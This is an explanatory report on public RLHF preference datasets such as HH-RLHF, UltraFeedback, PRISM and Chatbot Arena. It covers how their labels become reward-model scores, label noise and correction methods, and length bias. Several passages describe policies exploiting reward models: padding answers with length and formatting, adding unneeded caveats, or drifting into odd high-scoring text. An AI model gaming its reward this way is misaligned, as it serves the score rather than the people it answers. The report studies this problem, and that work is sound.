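# What public preference datasets reward, domain by domain

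## How preference datasets are made and turned into rewards

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or a language model; labels from a language model are called AI feedback. Companies and academic groups use the data late in the training of a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. They collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one or to give a single answer a reliable score. Training on such comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

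Preference datasets consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from the PRISM dataset. A participant asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL's reply was only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's reply named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct as of its last update and advice to check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice.

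A developer uses many thousands of pairs like this one to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The chat model, called the policy at this stage, then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy becomes more accurate if the reward model has learned to favor correct answers. But the reward model may have learned to favor responses that end with a suggestion to consult other sources, in which case the policy starts adding such suggestions whether or not anyone needs them.

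### Who writes, who answers and who judges

The public datasets differ at every step of this process. Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), one of the oldest, was built from crowdworkers' chats with the company's own models (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Stanford built its Human Preferences dataset, SHP, from Reddit threads. Cui, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters (2023, *UltraFeedback*). Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, had gathered over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it (2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Chen, Zheng and Zhu have since analysed a much larger log (2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

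Two groups set out to find disagreement between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe their work in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who made Community Alignment at Meta, describe theirs in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) mainly covers harmful requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version of Nvidia's HelpSteer series. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents Dolci, the post-training data for a fully open model.

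| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers in live chats | Anthropic models, mostly of 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one | About 169,000 comparisons |
| SHP, Stanford | Reddit users in 18 forums | Other Reddit users | Inferred from votes and posting times | 385,000 pairs |
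| UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues | Six public prompt sets | Four of 17 models for each prompt | GPT-4 scores four aspects from 1 to 5 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs |
| Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues | Visitors to the site | Two anonymous models | The same visitors: A, B, tie or both bad | 1.8 million votes in the August 2024 log |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 paid participants | Up to four of 21 models | The same participants, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 27,172 messages with rated responses |
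| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Raters, plus a preset list | Four candidates, most from a request for diverse values | 3,603 raters in five countries pick one of four | 233,319 comparisons |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues | Mostly language models | Small Llama models with light fine-tuning | People and AI jointly; helpfulness and harmlessness apart, or one overall choice | 166,800 pairs |
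| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Chatbot users, from public logs | Two of 17 models | Three to five specialists, in six steps of strength | 40,476 samples |
| Dolci, *Olmo 3* | Earlier open collections | Strong and weak open models | Model size for about half, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest | About 260,000 pairs |

Written instructions range from almost nothing to detailed scoring guides. Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they expected little fact-checking and noticed that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. At one point some twenty people accounted for about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic researchers' own labels on a sample agreed with the crowdworkers' about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

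The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF makes up roughly a quarter of the dataset. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies, so the conversation moved steadily towards worse behaviour. The other reply is labelled "chosen", though it is only the less harmful of the two and not necessarily good. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) takes up this point in an audit of the dataset's contents. Of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 come from the first model in the project. The helpfulness part has 44,000 comparisons from that model, 52,000 in which an early preference model had already selected the best of several drafts (usually sixteen), and 22,000 from models that had been through RLHF.

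GPT-4 had far more guidance as a rater than Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Cui and colleagues described what each score meant for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, showed GPT-4 all four responses together and asked for its reasons. They also collected responses from models of several sizes within the same family, so that a family's writing style would not be mistaken for quality. The models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Pythia-12B, so GPT-4 sometimes graded its own responses, and Wang and colleagues note its known bias towards them. The commonly used version of the dataset is smaller, with 64,000 pairs according to *Data Checklist* (2024), and some of the original scores contain errors.

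Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no definition of a good response. Each participant held six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Participants rated responses with a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they never saw. The researchers instructed the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Reddit users did not set out to compare comments, so Stanford inferred comparisons from the comments' scores. It counted a later comment as chosen when it scored higher than an earlier one, because the earlier comment had been visible for longer and had more time to collect votes. Reddit scores are public, and Stanford's documentation warns of herding, in which a high score attracts more votes.

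Nvidia publishes the rating guidelines for its HelpSteer datasets. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 American raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response earns full marks for correctness only if it includes all necessary details and contains nothing false or misleading. For the third version, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each sample that agreed best, then discarded the sample if those three were more than two steps apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but that figure was calculated after this filtering. The guidelines can also create preferences, for example by requiring raters of code to consider whether it has enough comments.

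About half of the pairs in Dolci have no rater in the usual sense. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 cover multi-turn conversations. The first group relies on the reasonable assumption that a large model's answer is usually better than a tiny model's, but a reward model cannot distinguish the large model's competence from its habits.

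### Three places for an artefact to enter

An artefact is a pattern that predicts the labels but that the dataset's makers did not mean to reward. To see where one can come from, it helps to follow Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt, A, B, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(A, B | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, A, B)

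Somebody supplies a prompt, something supplies two responses to it, and a rater supplies the label.

An uneven choice of prompts can cause problems even if every label is sound. Chehbouni and colleagues counted identity terms in HH-RLHF and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part, and "old" and "American" in the helpfulness part. A model trained on both parts is therefore trained on the religious terms disproportionately in conversations where someone is trying to provoke the assistant.

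The evidence on responses is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on that step alone. They had surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people differed widely in whether they preferred answers with secular or traditional values, and answers that stressed self-expression or security. Models showed little of this range. When a model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt by independent random sampling, the standard method, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no traditional answer, or no security-minded one. The group then took PRISM's prompts and had one GPT-4o judge label pairs of responses according to a target value. Models fine-tuned on the standard responses beat their originals on that value at rates close to chance. Models fine-tuned on responses from a prompt that asked for four answers representing diverse values won about 70 to 90 per cent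 of the time. Because the same judge labelled both sets, the difference came from the responses.

Labels can also change while prompts and responses stay the same. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also cast more of them over time. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Comparisons therefore seem more stable over time than judgements of whether an answer is acceptable, so the change may matter less for reward models, which mostly learn from comparisons. In a smaller example, HelpSteer3-Preference ratings from one labelling company cluster around "better", while those from another, which handled the multilingual prompts, cluster near a tie.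 Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The response step limits which preferences a dataset can reveal, so Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses often enough to reveal whether raters favor it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the raters chose. If both answers to every question about grief are secular, the dataset cannot reveal whether anyone would have liked a religious one.

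To find such features without guessing them beforehand, the group turned both responses in each pair into numerical representations of their meaning and subtracted one from the other. They passed the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense representation as a few active features that people can often name. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model then read example pairs and proposed a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". They used logistic regression to estimate each feature's win-rate change, which is how much it changes the predicted chance that a response is chosen, with length held constant. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone has a win-rate change of +9 percentage points.

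Measured above chance, the features had about two thirds of the predictive power of a reward model that the group fine-tuned on the same labels, which is a lot for four active features. The estimates are correlations, so responses with a given feature may win votes only because of something else that tends to accompany it. The group removed prompts with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so the results offer little evidence about mathematics or code.

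Raters in Community Alignment received the same instruction as raters in PRISM's conversations about values, but the two datasets gave them different kinds of answers to compare. PRISM had 21 models answer independently, and its pairs differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for varied answers, and its pairs differ in content, such as whether an answer brings up environmental concerns.

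### From labels to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

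Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give, that means minimising this loss:

Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If 100 raters see the same pair and 65 prefer A, the loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.65, which makes the gap ln(65/35), or about 0.62. If 90 prefer A, the gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.20. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 0.62 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 10.62 and 10. A reward model's score for a single response is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

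Each prompt in HH-RLHF or PRISM has one rater, and a single vote would push the gap between the two responses' scores towards infinity if the reward model treated each pair separately. It avoids this by using the same parameters for every pair. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Liu and colleagues show that if this number is a weighted sum of features of the text, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and the rejected response. Features that both responses share cancel out, while those that tend to accompany the chosen response gain weight, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it.

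Turning preferences into rewards discards some information. Crowdworkers on HH-RLHF could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Wang and colleagues leave ties out when training reward models. The formula also does not distinguish between 100 people who each lean slightly towards A and a group in which 65 firmly want A and 35 firmly want B.

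The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, while a Kullback-Leibler divergence penalty keeps its responses statistically close to those of the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the starting model gave them. In effect, a response's score is how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Dong and colleagues point out that in the ideal case, with no optimisation error, both methods lead to the same policy. Switching to DPO therefore does not protect against an artefact in the pairs.

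Developers often pool datasets before training a reward model. One of the mixtures Dong and colleagues trained on combines HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and a set of summaries. A single reward model then has to fit the differing preferences of crowdworkers, Reddit voters and GPT-4.

### What is public

Excluding Chatbot Arena, the datasets in the table hold roughly 1.6 million comparisons in total, although they count them in different units. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but the log of 1.8 million records only which model won and some details about each battle, without the prompts or responses. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which extends the Reddit approach to Stack Exchange, has between one and ten million rows. Newer collections with wider geographical coverage are smaller. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, has about 18,000 rows each for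 India and Brazil. Most public responses come from models several generations older than those now on sale.

Leading laboratories keep their preference data mostly private. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data costs around $500,000. He says the data arrives in batches, and much of the first batches is thrown away. Such contracts often forbid releasing the data. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private too. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took them down, but Lambert keeps a copy online. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a commercial model reflects what its raters were told to reward, and researchers learn about preference labels largely from public datasets.

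There are four main views of what those labels measure. The first is that they measure quality with some error. On this view, raters usually recognise the better answer, and the rest is label noise, meaning labels that the same rater or the written instructions would not support on careful review. The second is that they reward length and presentation, which raters can judge quickly. The third is that each dataset rewards what suits its own setting, so the same reply wins among Reddit users and loses among Anthropic's crowdworkers. The fourth is that raters want different things, so a split of 65 to 35 records two groups of people, and more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement.

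## The view that labels measure quality with some error

Developers who clean preference data usually assume that its labels record a shared judgement of quality plus some mistakes, because they can filter out or reverse mistakes.

This view implies how often raters should agree. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability a, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

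P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73 per cent between people judging answers to general instructions. That puts a at about 0.84, or roughly one wrong label in six. If Anthropic's researchers and the HH-RLHF crowdworkers make mistakes equally often, their 63 per cent agreement puts a at about 0.75, or one wrong label in four. Even at these error rates, independent mistakes largely cancel out because a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs.

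The best evidence for a shared signal comes from testing a reward model on the choices of people whose labels it was not trained on. Cui and colleagues trained one on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores alone and tested it on four sets of human preferences: the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Reddit-based SHP, an OpenAI dataset of summaries, and WebGPT, OpenAI's dataset of answers researched on the web. In each set, the model gave the higher score to the response people had chosen in 65 to 68 per cent of pairs. If GPT-4, crowdworkers and Reddit voters had no standards in common, the figure would be about 50. Adding training data from three of the four sources raised accuracy on those three by 4 to 7 points and left WebGPT unchanged, so part of what a reward model learns from a dataset is useful only on that dataset.

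### How much random error a reward model tolerates

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of labelling mistakes by adding them deliberately. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and LMSYS, a release of 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested each model on an evaluation set from the same source as its training data. Accuracy fell little until they had swapped 30 to 40 per cent of the labels. The table gives accuracy with 30 per cent swapped, as a percentage of peak accuracy.

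| Dataset | OPT, 350 million parameters | TinyLlama, 1 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMSYS | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

These percentages overstate how much of their learning the models retain, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model whose accuracy fell from 70 per cent to 50 would be no better than guessing, yet it would still keep 71 per cent of its peak accuracy. For a model that started at 70 per cent, the lowest figure in the table would mean an accuracy of 55 per cent, and a figure of 95 would mean 66.5 per cent, a small loss for so much damage to the labels.

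The Bradley-Terry model shows why random label errors do little damage. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer response A, and someone flips 30 per cent of their labels at random. A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A still has the majority, so a reward model with enough data ranks the two responses correctly. But the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(62/38), or 0.49.

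Shen and colleagues observed the same thing in their reward models. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but the order mostly stayed the same. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, flipping 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the original reward model was overconfident. Accuracy alone does not show the full effect of the flips, because policy training depends on the size of the score gaps. With the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, smaller gaps push the policy less strongly towards the better answer.

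### Why HH-RLHF looks noisier

As more labels were flipped, predictions from reward models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS fell towards 0.5 faster than those from the other models. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with, which would be consistent with how random errors compound. Flipping a random share e of the labels multiplies their distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are already wrong, half of that distance remains, and flipping another 30 per cent leaves a fifth. If only one label in ten is wrong at the start, the same flipping leaves about a third.

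Another possible explanation is that raters may have hardly any preference between replies that are nearly identical. Both replies in an HH-RLHF pair usually come from closely related Anthropic models, and the group found many more near-identical pairs there than in UltraFeedback when they compared numerical representations of the text. If raters have hardly any preference within such a pair, a prediction near 0.5 is correct and doesn't imply that they made a mistake.

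If labels on similar pairs were mostly noise, leaving those pairs out should help. The group tested this by comparing training on dissimilar pairs only with training on a random sample of the same size. The smallest reward model often did better with dissimilar pairs, but those with a billion parameters or more performed about the same either way. The similarity scores came from a small model that may have missed differences a larger one could use, so the test doesn't settle how many of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong.

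### How well GPT-4's scores match people's judgements

UltraFeedback should suit this view better than most datasets, because a single rater, GPT-4, applied written criteria throughout. Cui and colleagues calculated each response's reward by averaging GPT-4's scores for the four aspects. They also had GPT-4 critique each response on its own and give it one overall score. Reward models trained on the two kinds of score, with the same human data added, performed almost equally well on three of the human datasets. On WebGPT, the model trained on averaged scores reached 65.2 per cent and the one trained on overall scores reached 62.0. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 applied a more consistent standard when it saw all four responses together.

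To compare GPT-4 with people, the group asked three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 55 to 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 68.6 per cent of the time. With ties allowed, chance agreement is 33 per cent.

One would expect the rise from about 60 to 69 per cent if individual mistakes cancel out in a majority vote, but also if the students had different tastes and GPT-4's were close to the average. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback itself, so the figures describe GPT-4 as a judge more than they describe the dataset's labels.

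GPT-4 mostly agreed with the students on writing and question answering, but on coding, mathematics and logic it gave the group's own models fewer ties and more losses than the students did. An expert then worked out the right answers. When a win or loss was counted only where one model was right and the other wrong, the group's models won 42.1 per cent of comparisons, tied 26.3 per cent and lost 31.6 per cent. These results were close to the students' verdicts, so GPT-4 had probably underrated the models' reasoning.

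Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that UltraFeedback also contains pairs in which GPT-4 gave both responses the same score. Anyone turning these scores into preference pairs has to pick a winner arbitrarily. The resulting label isn't exactly wrong, since neither order would be right, but DPO trains on it as if it recorded a real preference.

### Filtering labels with a reward model

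Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five datasets commonly used for DPO: UltraFeedback; HelpSteer2; TuluDPO, a collection of about 273,000 pairs that includes UltraFeedback data; ORPO, a mixture of about 44,000 pairs; and Code-Preference-Pairs, with about 55,000. They used a Llama model to sort the prompts into twelve task categories and rate their clarity and difficulty. Requests for information made up about half of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Mathematics ranged from 3 per cent of HelpSteer2 to 29 per cent of ORPO, and requests for advice made up no more than 7 per cent of any dataset.

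They then scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model from Dong and colleagues. In the four general datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. They also charted agreement by task category, though without listing the figures, and report that in most categories the scores contradict the label for a considerable share of pairs. The problem therefore doesn't seem confined to a few kinds of prompt.

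Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, whose maker produced the rejected versions by inserting bugs into working code. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that syntax errors and missing features are easier to recognise than faults in prose. But the chosen versions also contain explanatory comments, and in many pairs the comments are the only difference. A reward model could match many of these labels by preferring commented code, without detecting any bugs.

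The group used its annotations to build a new mixture, UltraMix. It kept only pairs in which the prompt was clear and not trivially easy and FsfairX scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. It then dropped pairs whose chosen response had a low score, removed duplicate prompts, and added back some mathematics, code, reasoning and information requests because the filters had cut too many of them. UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 81 per cent of them from TuluDPO, and is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO.

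The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks after DPO training on different versions of the data.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO, only pairs where FsfairX agrees | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix with the FsfairX filter alone | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| UltraMix without the FsfairX filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, full recipe | 56.0 | 62.1 |

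UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models. Removing the disputed pairs from each of the five original datasets raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points, so training seems to go better without them. But a mixture of all five built using only this filter did worse than unfiltered TuluDPO, so much of UltraMix's advantage must come from its choice of prompts and balance of tasks.

The direction of a label mattered more than the size of the score gap. On HelpSteer3, keeping every pair whose label FsfairX agreed with improved the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Close comparisons seem worth keeping, which fits what Shen and colleagues found for similar responses.

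Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX an independent check, but Dong and colleagues trained it on HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, among other datasets. When FsfairX contradicts an UltraFeedback label, the label departs from the pattern in training data that includes UltraFeedback. The rater may have made a mistake, or may have been right where most others were wrong. Djuhera and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with another reward model, Skywork, and found similar distributions of score gaps in TuluDPO and ORPO, but the two models could still contradict the labels on different pairs.

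The benchmark scores are better evidence because a mathematics answer is right or wrong regardless of its FsfairX score. But nearly all 14 benchmarks have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about the quality of advice or opinions. Llama's largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where its score rose from 56.8 to 63.3. This gain accounts for over a fifth of its average improvement. Cui and colleagues had taken UltraFeedback prompts from TruthfulQA, so some of the test questions may have been in the training data.

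### Correcting labels during training

A filter discards a mislabelled pair, although the pair would still be useful with its label reversed. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to recover the information in such pairs in *PLC-DPO*. During training, their method, posterior label correction, keeps a label, reverses it or treats the pair as a tie.

It relies on the margin m, the gap that DPO already calculates between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. The method subtracts a running average from m and divides by a running standard deviation, which gives z. It then calculates three scores, where the c and τ terms are constants:

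clean = c₁ + z/τ₁

flipped = c₂ − z/τ₁

tie = c₃ − |z|/τ₂

A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. A large positive z puts most of the weight on the ordinary DPO loss, and a large negative z puts it on the same loss with the responses swapped. When z is near zero, more weight goes to a loss that discourages any large margin. The margins are not very informative early in training, so training starts with plain DPO. Training then adds the correction gradually, and most strongly for pairs where one of the three weights dominates.

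Cho and colleagues compared the resulting policies with policies trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, their method won 60.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO on average, while the best of five rival methods won 55.5 per cent. On Nectar and the ORPO mixture, two datasets that were already fairly clean, their method was about level with DPO. After the group flipped 30 per cent of the labels in each dataset, its win rates rose to 72.3 and 69.5 per cent.

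In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the method gave an average "flipped" weight of 0.47 to the altered pairs and 0.20 to the rest, so it separated the two groups, though far from perfectly. Reversing labels was also the most useful of its corrections. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing that option lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6.

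The judge in most of these comparisons was a newer Skywork reward model. The group also used it to check 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and its scores contradicted 22.9 per cent of the labels, within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found with FsfairX. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. With Claude as the judge, the win rate fell from 61.4 to 56.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where Claude judged a sample of 200 responses, and from 76.9 to 61.3 per cent on the 80 Vicuna prompts. The method still beat the alternatives, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge.

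Even perfect labels would not solve every problem, since the better of two answers can still be poor. When the group trained on HH-RLHF, all the methods eventually made the policy worse, because the old responses in the dataset were below the standard of the starting model. PLC-DPO delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

### Errors that lean one way

Most of these experiments add mistakes at random, whereas real raters may share habits. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels as a mixture in which some follow the preference the developer wants to capture and others follow a bias that depends on the content of the responses, such as a liking for length.

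Systematic labelling errors can reverse a preference that random errors would only weaken. Suppose 80 per cent of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers. If coin tosses replace 40 per cent of the labels, the shorter answer still gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68 per cent. If those 40 per cent come instead from raters who always pick the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

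Afzali and colleagues tested several training methods on UltraFeedback data with an artificial bias towards long answers. The rDPO method, a variant of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels, had the highest win rate against the starting model (57 to 58 per cent, as judged by GPT-4), but it also produced the longest answers. Its answers averaged 450 tokens with 30 per cent biased labels and 472 with 50 per cent, compared with 407 and 418 for ordinary DPO. The test used only 150 prompts, and GPT-4's judgments may have been biased towards longer answers.

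A second experiment avoided that complication by reversing labels so that they rewarded harmful replies. When these labels made up 5 per cent of the data, rDPO's responses were slightly less harmful than DPO's, according to a separate reward model. At 15 per cent they were more harmful, scoring 3.96 against DPO's 3.67. Allowing for random mistakes had not protected the policy from mistakes that consistently favoured harmful replies.

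Label correction has the same problem. If most raters share a habit, the policy can learn it before correction begins. Then, when a careful rater's label goes against the habit, the margin is negative and PLC-DPO may reverse the label. Cho and colleagues took several precautions against this self-confirmation, but they acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the starting model share systematic errors. Filtering with a reward model trained on similar labels can also cause this problem, by discarding the pairs that would have corrected the habit.

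Afzali and colleagues propose an alternative that begins with a small extra dataset for each suspected bias. They train the model on these examples with a special phrase in the prompt, so that the phrase switches the biased behaviour on. The main training then steers the policy away from whatever the model does when the phrase is present. This method produced the least harmful responses in the second experiment, with a score of 2.94 at the 15 per cent level. In the length experiment, its answers averaged about 360 tokens, though its win rate was roughly 10 points below rDPO's. The method can only remove a bias that someone has already identified well enough to collect examples of.

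## The view that labels reward length and presentation

Biases that raters share can mislead a reward model in a way that random mistakes can't, and the best documented is a preference for long answers. Someone comparing two answers about tax law can't check every claim in a minute or two, but can immediately see which is longer and which has headings and bullet points. If raters often decide on that basis, a reward model will score long, heavily formatted answers highly, and the policy will learn to write them.

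### Length in public datasets

Dong and colleagues measured the average length of chosen and rejected responses in ten datasets. They counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Dataset | Main content | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit answers | 173.6 | 88.8 | +95% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 279.5 | 211.1 | +32% |
| HelpSteer | General instructions | 116.4 | 89.3 | +30% |
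| HH-RLHF | Chats with an assistant | 82.2 | 73.6 | +12% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Code | 427.6 | 400.6 | +7% |
| Argilla-Math | Mathematics | 276.5 | 265.3 | +4% |
| UltraInteract | Mathematics and code | 396.6 | 416.7 | −5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 30,000-pair version | Harmful requests | 70.4 | 74.6 | −6% |
| Capybara | Multi-turn chats | 348.4 | 401.9 | −13% |
| OpenOrca | General instructions | 165.4 | 260.5 | −37% |

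The largest positive differences are in answers to general questions. Differences are small for code and mathematics, and slightly negative in UltraInteract, which pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. The results for OpenOrca and Capybara are harder to explain, because GPT-4 labeled both, as it did UltraFeedback, where longer responses did well.

The gap also depends on how researchers draw the pairs. Dong and colleagues used every possible UltraFeedback pair except ties. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used a version with about one pair per prompt, in which chosen responses averaged 198 words, 13 per cent more than the 175 for rejected ones. In a release of Chatbot Arena votes, they found averages of 192 and 160 words, so visitors to the site also tended to pick the longer answer.

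*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found an average length difference of only 2.9 words in HH-RLHF, with the two responses about equally long in most pairs. It used the full training set of 160,800 pairs, while Dong and colleagues used 115,396, close to the size of the helpfulness part alone. The harmlessness pairs may account for the smaller average, since refusals are usually short and crowdworkers often had reason to count them as less harmful.

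Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. Several of the datasets are mixtures or new versions of others, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent cases.

### How much of the reward is length

Average lengths don't show how heavily a reward model relies on length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed attempt to measure this, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, votes on Stack Exchange decided which of two technical answers counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each HH-RLHF prompt, with an added instruction, such as a request to be unhelpful, that was meant to make one of them worse,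 so no raters were involved.

The group trained a reward model on each dataset and then trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels matched by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
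| Average response before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

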